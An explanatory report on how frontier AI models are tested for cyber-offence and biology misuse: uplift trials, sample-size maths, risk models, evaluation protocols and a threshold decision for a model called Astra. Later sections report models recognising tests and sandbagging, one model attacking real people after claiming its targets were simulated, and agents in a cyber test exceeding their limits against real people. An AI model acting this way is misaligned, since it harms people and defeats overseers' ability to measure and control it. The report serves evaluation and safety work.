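The 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues tried no longer made several of those mistakes and handled badly written prompts better. A new trial might therefore find more uplift, though the old transcripts cannot show how much.

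Existing tests may also be too tidy. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that they use charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas everyday laboratory work involves ambiguous images and failed experiments. OpenAI's replacement uses raw data from 100 routine tasks. This should make written tests more like laboratory work, but the model still answers the questions itself, so the test does not measure whether a novice could act on its advice.

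### The cyber-offence trial

AISI commissioned RAND, an American research institute, to run a similar trial in cyber-offence between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers divided 157 people, some novices and others with technical backgrounds, equally between a group with AI and a group without. Participants in both groups attempted three multi-step attacks on test systems.

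On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Most of the study's estimates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI taught them some basics or encouraged them to keep going.

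| Study | Participants | Task | Models | Effect of AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory steps for building a harmless virus | Mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Completion ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Written and computer-based biology | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87) |
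| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical people | Three multi-step attacks | o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others | Easiest attack: +18 points for novices, +5 for technical people; study's estimates mostly not significant |

Active Site used models without their safety filters, whereas in the RAND trial the models refused requests from half of the people who had AI. Of those people, 40% had to try again at least three times. The RAND result may therefore understate how much the models could help a determined attacker.

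Newer tools soon made the cyber result out of date. Four weeks after RAND published the trial, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with models available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and solving all of them cost less than $20. The operators wrote simple prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck. People in the earlier trial had eight hours and a chatbot, and nearly all failed at the harder attacks.

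The second study had no comparison group, so it did not measure uplift in the usual sense. But a novice who can install an agent that completes the whole attack does not need to understand its advice, so the difference between what a model can do and what a novice can do with it becomes very small. In the biology laboratory, that difference was large.

### How many people a study needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a rise in success from 10% to 20%. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of announcing an effect when there is none, and want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

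n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. The calculation gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196, so the study needs about 200 people per group and 400 altogether, more than twice as many as in either the Active Site or the RAND trial. With about 78 people per group, as RAND had, success would have to rise from 10% to about 27% for the study to have the same power. Dividing the participants by skill reduces the power of each comparison further.

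Small increases in a low success rate are even harder to detect, although they could matter a great deal if thousands of people were trying to cause harm. A study would need more than 1,000 people per group to reliably detect even a tenfold rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 1%.

Active Site recruited about 75 people per group because it expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. The real rates were far lower, at 6.6% in the internet group. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take around 320 people per group, by the formula above.

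Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in the laboratory. A trial with 400 people on the same schedule would need 62,400 hours of supervised bench time. METR estimates that the actual trial cost $1.9 million, and says it took four people more than a year. It regards skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial's cost falls between those of two leading written biology tests, estimated at $0.4 million and $2.9 million.

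According to METR, a developer usually has a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release, so even an eight-week trial with everything already set up would finish too late. Developers launched four new frontier models during the Active Site trial. Participants received two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, partway through, and could switch freely between companies' models. This was realistic, but a threshold determination is about one model, and the trial cannot show how much any one model helped.

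METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. If a trial showed more uplift than the quicker tests had, a company could strengthen the safeguards on a model it had already released. This works only if the company still controls the model, so it would not help with open-weight ones.

### From test scores to expected harm

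An uplift result is only one input to expected harm, and quantitative risk models try to combine it with the others. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine of them, each for a different kind of cyberattack, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. In simplified form, each model calculates:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

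The researchers first used threat intelligence and past cases to estimate each factor for a world with little or no AI. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had a model with a given score on Cybench or BountyBench, two of the hacking tests described earlier. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For all nine scenarios, the researchers had AI models play the part of experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The researchers then used a computer to draw many random combinations from the estimates and produce a range for the total harm.

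In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of the time increased the expected harm, and all four factors contributed. Because the factors are multiplied together, if AI makes each one 1.5 times as large, the harm becomes about five times as large. Errors multiply too, so if the experts' estimate of every factor is twice the true value, the total is 16 times too high. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

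The weakest assumption is that experts can predict criminals' behaviour from a benchmark score. A Cybench score shows how many competition tasks a model can solve, but it is weak evidence of how many more people will take up ransomware. The experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The simulated experts gave similar probabilities to the human ones but lower figures for quantities. Once models saturate a benchmark, a more dangerous model would get the same estimated risk as its predecessor.

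*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the American nuclear regulator uses expert estimates for power plants, and argues that early AI risk models largely have to rely on them too because so few AI-enabled disasters have happened. But experts did badly when researchers could check their forecasts of AI uplift. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the Active Site results. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists did worst, with a median forecast of 40%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, came closest at 16%.

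The forecasters also gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion. They raised it to 0.7% when asked to imagine a later trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. They evidently thought laboratory skill was only one of the obstacles to an outbreak. If they are right, a developer cannot treat a fivefold uplift as a fivefold increase in risk.

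The basic structure of these risk models works in both fields, but the data are much better for cyber-offence. Cyberattacks happen constantly, so analysts can use incomplete records to estimate how many attackers there are and how much they usually take. Deliberate large-scale biological attacks are so rare that analysts mostly have to guess at the same factors.

### What carries over between the two fields

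Random assignment, an internet-only comparison group, the sample-size calculation and forecasts collected before the trial work equally well for hacking and biology. The forecasts help show whether the result should change anyone's mind.

Stand-in tasks are less like the real ones in biology than in cyber-offence, because a biology study has to assume that skills practised on a harmless organism transfer to a dangerous one. Active Site also supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants do each task separately, so they never had to set up a laboratory or complete the whole process. Grading is also slower in biology, because cells take days to grow.

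In cyber-offence, evaluators can often replace a human trial with a cheap test of an agent, as RAND did, because a novice could probably use the same agent to launch any attack it can complete by itself. In biology, someone still has to do the bench work, so a model's score alone is much weaker evidence of what a novice could achieve. Neither the agent test nor the model's score is a good measure of how much AI helps experts. A skilled hacker may be able to do more with an agent than the agent can do alone, and METR expects trials with teams of expert biologists to be much harder to run than trials with novices, because experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define.

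Sperisen and colleagues also recommend running cyber trials against human defenders who can detect an attack and respond to it. This would make the results more realistic, but also dependent on how good those defenders were. The trials would also lose some of the speed and low cost that make cyber-offence easier to study than biology.

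## Common protocols for running and reporting tests

A model's hacking score depends on the test conditions, and the tester chooses most of them. For example, a model might face 100 hacking tasks. On 40 of them, it has a 50% chance of success on each attempt. It refuses 8 of those 40 when its safeguards are on, and another 12 take more tokens than a small budget allows. It cannot solve the other 60 tasks legitimately, but in 10 of them it can always find the hidden string through a shortcut, such as a solution file that the tester left on the machine by mistake.

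| Test conditions | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Small token budget, safeguards on, one attempt, shortcuts don't count | 10% |
| Same, with a larger token budget | 16% |
| Same, with safeguards off as well | 20% |
| Same, counting the best of five attempts | 39% |
| Same, with a grader that accepts shortcuts | 49% |

Each score is correct for its test conditions. If a developer had set a cutoff of 30%, whether the model exceeded it would depend on the conditions the developer chose.

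A better scaffold alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one test from 5% to 71%. Tools also matter, since a model with internet access can download a program that it would otherwise have to write. The choice of server can matter too, because companies that host a model sometimes store its numbers less precisely to save computing power (quantisation) or limit how much text it can read at once. Two testers who select the same model by name can therefore be testing systems with different abilities.

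### The international guidance of July 2026

A shared protocol fixes these conditions in advance, or at least requires testers to record them. Ten governments and their institutes agreed on part of such a protocol in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which they completed in July 2026 through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China, where Moonshot AI develops the open-weight Kimi models, is not a member.

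The network wrote the guidance for third-party evaluators who use existing tests and have a program or another AI model grade the answers. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, an earlier document from the American standards agency. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the first public draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft has three parts, on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The network's guidance covers largely the same topics as the first two parts and refers readers to NIST for more detail at nearly every step.

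In July the network still linked to that first draft, and NIST's news list showed no final version in early December. The members have therefore based their guidance on a draft that NIST may still change.

### From a question to a score

The network asks evaluators to start with why they are testing, because comparing two models and assessing the risk of cyber misuse may require different tests. They should then define the construct, the exact ability they want to measure, and state what they are leaving out. For example, "hacking ability" is too broad, but "turning a described flaw in a browser into an attack that runs any command" is specific enough to test. If an ability has several components, evaluators should measure them separately.

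Evaluators next choose the tasks. They should read some of them, check that the difficulty suits the models, and consider whether a model may have seen the answers in training. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's institute advises testers with little time or money to first ask which results would change the next decision, then begin with quick, inexpensive tests to see whether a more thorough one is worthwhile.

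The network also warns that automated grading can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score. In hacking tests, a program can instantly check whether a model has found a hidden string, but it is much harder to determine whether a real security team would have noticed the intrusion. A suite of easily graded tasks could therefore provide a lot of evidence about whether a model can break in but very little about whether it can stay undetected.

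### Tuning without fooling oneself

Elicitation is largely trial and error. The tester rewrites an unclear instruction, changes how much the model reasons before it answers, and tries again. The tester risks keeping whichever version happened to do well.

Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same ten tasks, and the model has a 50% chance of solving each task whichever prompt is used. Each prompt has about a 5% chance of scoring 80% or more. If the results are independent, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one of the 20 will score that high. The tester could then report 80% for a model whose true success rate is 50%.

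The network says that failing to guard against this is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets. Evaluators use perhaps two to five tasks to explore the model's behaviour and 70–80% for tuning. They run the final test on the remaining 20–30%, which they must not look at beforehand. They should also record the settings they rejected and explain their final choice.

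These proportions suit a benchmark with thousands of questions better than they suit most hacking tests. Cybench has 40 tasks, so only 8 to 12 would remain for the final score, and OpenAI's set of 20 recent browser flaws would leave only 4 to 6. If a model solved 5 out of 10 tasks, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from 19% to 81%. The network says that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of tasks matters more, but there is no good way to split a small suite.

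A tester cannot split a single cyber range into one part for tuning and another for testing. AISI could tune its scaffold on The Last Ones and report results on Zero Energy, but only if settings that work on one network also suit the other. Tuning and testing on the same network is arguably acceptable, because an attacker who has chosen a target can also try 20 prompts on it. The resulting score is a fair estimate of what a persistent attacker could do to that network, but a less reliable estimate for other networks.

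### Scoring and repeated runs

Evaluators need to decide how to combine repeated attempts before they see the results. A model with a 40% chance of solving a task on each try would score 92% if its best of five attempts counted, but only 32% if at least three of the five had to succeed. Best-of-five scoring usually suits a hacking threshold, while the average across attempts is better for estimating costs. The network lets evaluators choose the method but wants them to name it in their report.

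When a program cannot check an answer, another AI model can grade it against a detailed list of criteria. The network recommends comparing a sample of those grades with grades given by people, and suggests using several AI graders and measuring how often they agree.

Repeating a test helps because a model can give different answers to the same question, even at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. But repetition doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. For example, a model might always solve 10 of 20 tasks and never solve the other 10. Even after a thousand runs, the standard error of its estimated success rate on tasks of that kind would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 11 percentage points.

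Statisticians can separate the two kinds of uncertainty with a generalised linear mixed model, which treats each result as depending on both the AI model's ability and the task's difficulty. For its report AI 800-3, NIST applied the method to 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks, none of which tested hacking, and found that it often measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The method should suit hacking suites, where difficulty varies widely, but it cannot make up for having very few tasks.

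Testers can also save money by stopping early when the result is clear. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has released a tool called optstop, which it says continues running tasks whose results are still uncertain and stops the others.

### Reading the logs

Evaluators cannot tell from a final score whether the model solved the problem, found the answer online or gave up because a tool was broken. The network recommends keeping everything the model received and produced, along with the grader's output, the model version, the hosting company and the exact version of the test code. Evaluators should start with small runs to catch faults and compare early results with the developer's published scores, since a large gap may mean the hosting company is running a weakened version of the model.

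A single run may use 73 million tokens, so people can't read every log. NIST gives the logs to reviewer models, together with the intended solution and examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating. Each model's output includes its findings, the relevant messages and a confidence score from 1 to 10. NIST then combines the scores from several reviewer models. It also marks cases where cheating led directly to success, so testers can report results with and without those cases. The reviewer models make mistakes, so the network recommends checking a sample of their work by hand.

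Shared software makes much of this easier. In 2024, AISI released its testing program, Inspect, and a companion collection that now has more than 200 ready-made evaluations. AISI reports that Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI models, replaced its own system with Inspect after a three-month trial, and that METR has built its testing platform on Inspect. In June 2026, AISI also published a guide to the systems needed to run tests, including how to isolate the tests and host large models.

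Laboratories that use Inspect can more easily read each other's logs and repeat each other's tests. Their scores may still not be comparable, because they can choose different token budgets, prompts and numbers of attempts.

### What a report should contain

AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists principles that members of the network had agreed on by February 2026. Under these principles, evaluators should describe each test separately, including the elicitation, in enough detail for others to repeat it. They should also estimate the uncertainty and explain the main findings in terms that a non-specialist can follow. But the members and AI companies who discussed report templates could not agree on how flexible a template should be.

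That disagreement matters for threshold determinations because a very flexible template lets a developer leave out the entry that would explain a low score, while a rigid one may require entries that make no sense for an unusual test. STREAM (ChemBio) is already a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities. A cyber version could require every report to state the token budget, the number of attempts, the state of the safeguards, the tools, the internet access and the defences, and leave everything else optional.

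In its glossary, the network also describes preregistration as best practice. Testers who preregister write down and approve their experiments, and draft the report, before they get the model. Preregistration would make it harder for a developer to switch from best-of-five scoring to the average after seeing an unwelcome result. It would also fit well with publishing a cutoff score for each test in advance.

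### What the guidance leaves out

The network's July guidance does not cover tests of AI agents, uplift studies, the design of new tests or the interpretation of results, all of which cyber thresholds depend on.

The strongest evidence that Astra was Critical comes from a kind of test outside the guidance, because it has an agent attack a simulated network. Google DeepMind's threshold is about uplift. Public hacking benchmarks become saturated within months, so testers have to keep building new ones. Even with perfect test results, someone would still have to decide how many hardened systems count as "many".

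For agents, the omissions are less serious than they look, because the network says much of its advice applies to them too. It refers readers elsewhere for the additional problems that agents raise, such as designing the scaffold and isolating the agent. NIST's draft covers agent systems, and METR has published an example protocol. After the July meeting, the network chose agents as a priority for its next guidance, according to AISI.

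NIST has begun to fill the gap on uplift with a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which it opened for comment on 24 November with a deadline in February 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the American government's current name for AI in general. Interpretation will be harder to standardise, because it depends on how much risk a company or government will accept.

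The institutes have more experience of jointly testing agents than the guidance suggests. In July 2025 they reported on a joint exercise covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The British and American institutes also jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and Kimi K3 in July 2026. Such exercises are the best way to check whether a protocol is specific enough. If two institutes follow it separately on the same model and their scores differ by more than chance would explain, the protocol fails to specify something that affects the scores.

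In February, the members and companies still disagreed about whether every test needs a theory of how the ability would lead to harm, how much to publish, what to measure first when money is short, and how to test a whole AI product instead of the model inside it. The last question matters for hacking tests, because performance at hacking depends heavily on the scaffold.

### Equal settings or best performance

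To measure how dangerous a model is, a tester should adjust the prompts, scaffold and budget to suit it, because an attacker would. A tester has good reason to keep these the same when ranking models, but the ranking can change after tuning. Suppose one model solves 30% of a set of tasks with shared settings and another solves 20%. If the first solves 35% and the second 45% after two weeks of tuning, the shared settings put the wrong model first.

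NIST supports both custom and standardised AI evaluations. Its AI 200-2 draft gives organisations a method for building their own evaluations so that they need not rely on one-size-fits-all tests (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). A month earlier, NIST launched AITE, a voluntary testing programme that offers everyone the same data, measures and scoring. Defense One (2026) reports that AITE will begin with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it does not yet cover hacking.

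As a compromise, the network proposes that evaluators should always grade answers the same way, but may tune the prompts and settings for each model to find its best performance, provided they document what they did.

Documenting test conditions does not always make results comparable. ExploitGym reports that OpenAI removed the time limit that Claude Mythos Preview had faced, but readers cannot tell how Claude Mythos Preview would have done without that limit unless someone runs it again.

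Documentation does not make the effort equal either, since a tester can spend a month on one model and an afternoon on another and record both accurately. A protocol could instead fix the effort, for example at two weeks of staff time and $10,000 of computing for each model. That would be fairer than fixing the prompt, though a developer could still achieve more in those two weeks than an outsider, because it knows the model better and can train it further.

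Common grading requires agreement on whether a model gets credit for exploiting a different flaw from the one in the task. ExploitBench can give credit for this, but ExploitGym does not. Two institutes using these different graders could therefore disagree about the same successful attack, even if each applied its grader consistently.

The compromise works better if testers run each model twice. The first run could use a simple shared setup that stays the same for years, so that people can compare models and follow progress. For the second, testers could tune the setup for the model and report the best result, with the time and money it took. A threshold determination should rest mainly on the tuned run, because a capability threshold concerns what a model can do, not how it ranks against other models. The tuned score is still only a lower bound on the model's ability, as Barnett and Thiergart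 argue for all successful tests.

A single average may also hide how consistent a model is. In a comment on NIST's January draft, researchers at Princeton argue that accuracy is not enough and that reliability should be a separate objective. Unreliability makes a model worse for most products. It may not matter to an attacker who can easily retry, but consistency matters a great deal in a long attack where one bad mistake can end the attempt.

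### Models that recognise tests or hold back

OpenAI's newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and a test environment may reveal more than its designers expect. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported placing an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of the operators was, and reconstructed part of its research history.

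A model that recognizes it is being tested can skew the results in different ways, depending on the test. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses "safety evaluation" to mean a test of how readily a model causes or contributes to harm. A model that recognizes such a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. In a capability evaluation, it might hold back to seem less dangerous, or try harder if it concludes that the victims in the scenario aren't real.

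In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) report some evidence of such reasoning in Claude Mythos 5, which had acted against real people during a cyber test in July 2026. In simulated versions of that test, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

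The same case shows how hard it is to tell why a model behaves well. Newer models did better, but Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether this was because of improved training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The network recommends that evaluators report any case where a model mentions that it may be in a test, and discuss how this could have affected the result. A model may also notice that it is being tested without saying so, and researchers don't yet have a settled way to measure this.

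Testers can check for deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, by reading the model's reasoning for signs that it is holding back or by studying its internal activity. They can also train it briefly on similar tasks, since a sudden large improvement suggests that it already had the ability. Finally, they can check whether the model solves hard tasks but fails easy ones. This sign is weak on its own because the difficulty labels may be wrong, as Irregular's labels seem to be.

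A more direct experiment gives the model two versions of each task, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success from 60% to 50%, testers would need about 385 runs of each version, by the same formula used to size an uplift study. This is affordable for short hacking exercises. On a range like Zero Energy, at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run, the experiment would cost about $129,000 and take more than 11,000 hours of running time, though many runs could happen at once. It also works only if the second version looks like ordinary use.

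AISI has compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging in an auditing game, in which one team prepares models that may be hiding something and another team tries to find out whether they are. Such games are useful because the first team knows the right answer, so the second team's findings can be checked. But a model trained to underperform may not behave like one that underperforms without such training, so a method that works in the game could still fail in a real evaluation.

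### Open tests and secret tests

Anyone can repeat an open test and find its faults, as OpenAI did with the public grader for SEC-bench Pro. The main weakness of open tests is contamination.

A secret test avoids much of this, but outsiders have to trust the tester. If Irregular's difficulty labels are wrong, other researchers cannot inspect the private challenges to find out why. Using a test can also make it less secret, because an evaluator who reaches a model through the developer's own servers has to send the questions there, and the developer may be able to store them.

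AITE keeps its test data secret, so the models have not seen it. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* explains that this should give more rigorous results than conventional public benchmarks. Canada's institute wants evaluators to be as open as possible about their purpose and methods, but to withhold hazardous material such as cyber datasets and successful ways around a model's safeguards.

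The case for some secrecy is stronger in hacking than in most fields, because a good test may contain a working attack on software that people still use. That reason no longer applies once users have installed the fix. An evaluator could therefore keep a new test private while using it, then publish it with the old logs after retiring it. If the evaluator also published a cryptographic hash of the test at the start (a short code that would change if anyone altered the file), outsiders could later confirm that the published test was the one used.

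A second institute can rerun part of a private test. An evaluator can also give models a public test set and a private one of similar difficulty. A model that does much better on the public set has probably seen it in training. The two sets need the same scoring rules, which OpenAI's two ExploitBench sets did not have.

### Containing the test

Testing a model that can attack computers is risky, so a cyber protocol has to include containment. In July 2026, AI agents went beyond the limits of an AISI cyber test and took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of its security alert, and found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

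The testers had allowed internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do with an attacker's resources. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered the internet access quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed for use while the test ran.

A third problem, which affected both measurement and safety, was that faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe the task had no solution within its intended limits. A failure in such a run is weak evidence about the model's ability. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks may push models towards more extreme methods, although some agents broke the limits even when they had everything they needed. The institute now does extra checks to confirm that tasks can be solved by the intended route.

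AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By October it could resume most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had tightened its control of internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

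These changes also affect the scores. Without internet access, a model's score could fall because it can't look up the answers, which makes the test fairer, or because it can't download tools, which may hide what it can do. A difference between scores from before and after August may therefore reflect the network controls as much as the models. Testers could separate the two effects by rerunning an older model under the new conditions.

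NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, from technical controls to telling the government and the public when something goes wrong. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* recommends giving agents few permissions and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It warns against relying only on instructions to the model or on the model's built-in safeguards, which testers may have disabled.

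These protocols are voluntary so far. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it hopes such practices will later inform formal technical standards, but that it does not want to impose requirements itself. European law, by contrast, already sets some requirements for the quality of developers' tests.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

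Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next, its perplexity over N tokens is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Perplexity needs no scaffold or grader, and it can show small improvements that a pass-or-fail test would miss. To compare results, companies would have to use the same private text and correct for differences in how their models divide text into tokens.

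Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that the idea would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. A company could presumably use this training to make a model better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text.

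The first objection is especially strong for hacking. A better scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score without changing the model, so the model's perplexity could not have changed. A sharp fall in perplexity might be a good reason to start a full round of cyber tests early, but it could not replace them.

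## How results are combined into a threshold decision

OpenAI has not published a formula for deciding from cyber test results whether a model has crossed a threshold. It makes a judgement based on benchmark scores and experts' findings together. GPT-6 Astra is the first model it has judged Critical, and the public evidence for that decision built up over four months.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, a view it had reached the night before after a few days of testing. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had crossed the threshold, and it released the model two days later. By then it was also encrypting stored copies of the model and testing the model's behaviour before letting staff use it,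 according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

On 1 December, three months after OpenAI's verdict, AISI said that its results on Zero Energy also supported the Critical rating. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that OpenAI's published evidence mostly concerns the zero-day half of the definition, while AISI's concerns the half about novel attacks. AISI found a separate reason for the rating rather than repeating OpenAI's tests.

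### The expert-led tests

Security researchers who use AI to look for flaws normally steer it by pointing it at promising code and stopping it when it reaches a dead end. OpenAI wanted to know what Astra could do without that help, so it let its experts watch for safety problems and check the results, but not suggest ideas or influence the direction of the research. Astra received a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools. It had web access and could divide the work among up to 64 AI subagents working in parallel.

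After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. The finished attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra took no more than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user account to full control.

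These tests are the strongest part of OpenAI's case because the targets were real and the flaws were new. OpenAI withheld the product names and settings to protect the software's users. It mentions "several" such evaluations but gives results for only two targets, so readers cannot tell whether Astra failed on others.

### The Critical definition beside the evidence

| Phrase in the definition | Evidence | How well it fits |
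|---|---|---|
| "functional zero-day exploits" | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system | Strong |
| "all severity levels" | No breakdown by severity | Unclear |
| "many" | Two expert-led targets, plus successes in other tests | Weak without a count |
| "hardened" (systems) | An official browser release and a hardened operating system | Good for these two |
| "real-world critical systems" | Widely used software, but no power station or weapons system | Depends on what counts as critical |
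| "without human intervention" | No expert hints, but one follow-up request | Good |
| "end-to-end novel strategies" | Zero Energy, which had no planted route | Novel, but the models could skip the first stage |
| "hardened targets" | Zero Energy, with some protections off and no defenders | Partial |
| "only a high level desired goal" | AISI gave the models an objective and no guidance | Strong |

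The follow-up request in the browser test is a borderline case of human intervention. The experts gave Astra no technical help, but they noticed that its first success was on the wrong build and asked it to keep working. An attacker would also have noticed when the exploit failed on a victim's computer, so it seems fair to treat the request as a new goal.

The word "many" is a bigger problem. Adding the results from Sandbox Bench would make OpenAI's total look more impressive without showing that Astra can break into many hardened, critical systems. This new internal test has 22 targets modelled on software in OpenAI's own systems, but OpenAI says its security does not depend on that software because other protections surround it. Astra broke into 10 of the targets and GPT-5.6 Sol into one. All but one of the flaws in the test were zero-days.

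The main doubt about Zero Energy is whether "end-to-end" is accurate, because a router mistake let the models skip the first stage of the attack. Thesis9 reports that AISI considers this similar to starting with a foothold inside the network. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting outside the network and starting inside it separately, which should show whether the models can complete the stage they skipped.

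The structure of the definition helps OpenAI justify the rating, because a model needs to meet only one of the two halves, although it must satisfy every phrase in that half. Suppose an assessor is 70% confident that Astra meets the zero-day half and 70% confident that it meets the novel-attack half. If the doubts are independent, the chance that it meets at least one is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 91%. The true figure would be lower, because both halves depend on what "hardened" means, but two imperfect sets of evidence can still justify the rating better than either could alone. In September, OpenAI had published little evidence for the novel-attack half, so its decision rested mainly on the zero-day half.

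### The disagreement over "hardened"

Irregular ran its own tests of Astra and concluded that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI reported this finding in Astra's system card, shortly after describing how Astra had broken into a hardened browser.

Both statements can be true. Irregular described only its own tests, and failures there do not cancel a verified success elsewhere.

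The two sets of tests also gave Astra different resources. OpenAI let it work on one browser for 41 hours with up to 64 subagents, or up to about 2,600 agent-hours. Irregular ran 226 challenges without public internet access and does not state in its article on Astra how long each attempt lasted. OpenAI supplied the source code for its targets, whereas in one of Irregular's phone challenges Astra had to figure out how the software worked without the source code.

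The meaning of "hardened" also varies. Irregular's article doesn't define "fully hardened", and the targets' protections differed from test to test.

| Test | Protections | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, browser | Official release | Source code; the browser opens the attacker's file | Commands run outside the sandbox |
| OpenAI, operating system | Hardened settings, details withheld | Ordinary user account | Full control of the machine |
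| Irregular, browser engine | Sandbox off | Access to the engine | Control inside one process |
| AISI, Zero Energy | Security software on; Credential Guard off; no updates from September 2026 onwards | Network access without a login | Control of the research section's Windows computers |

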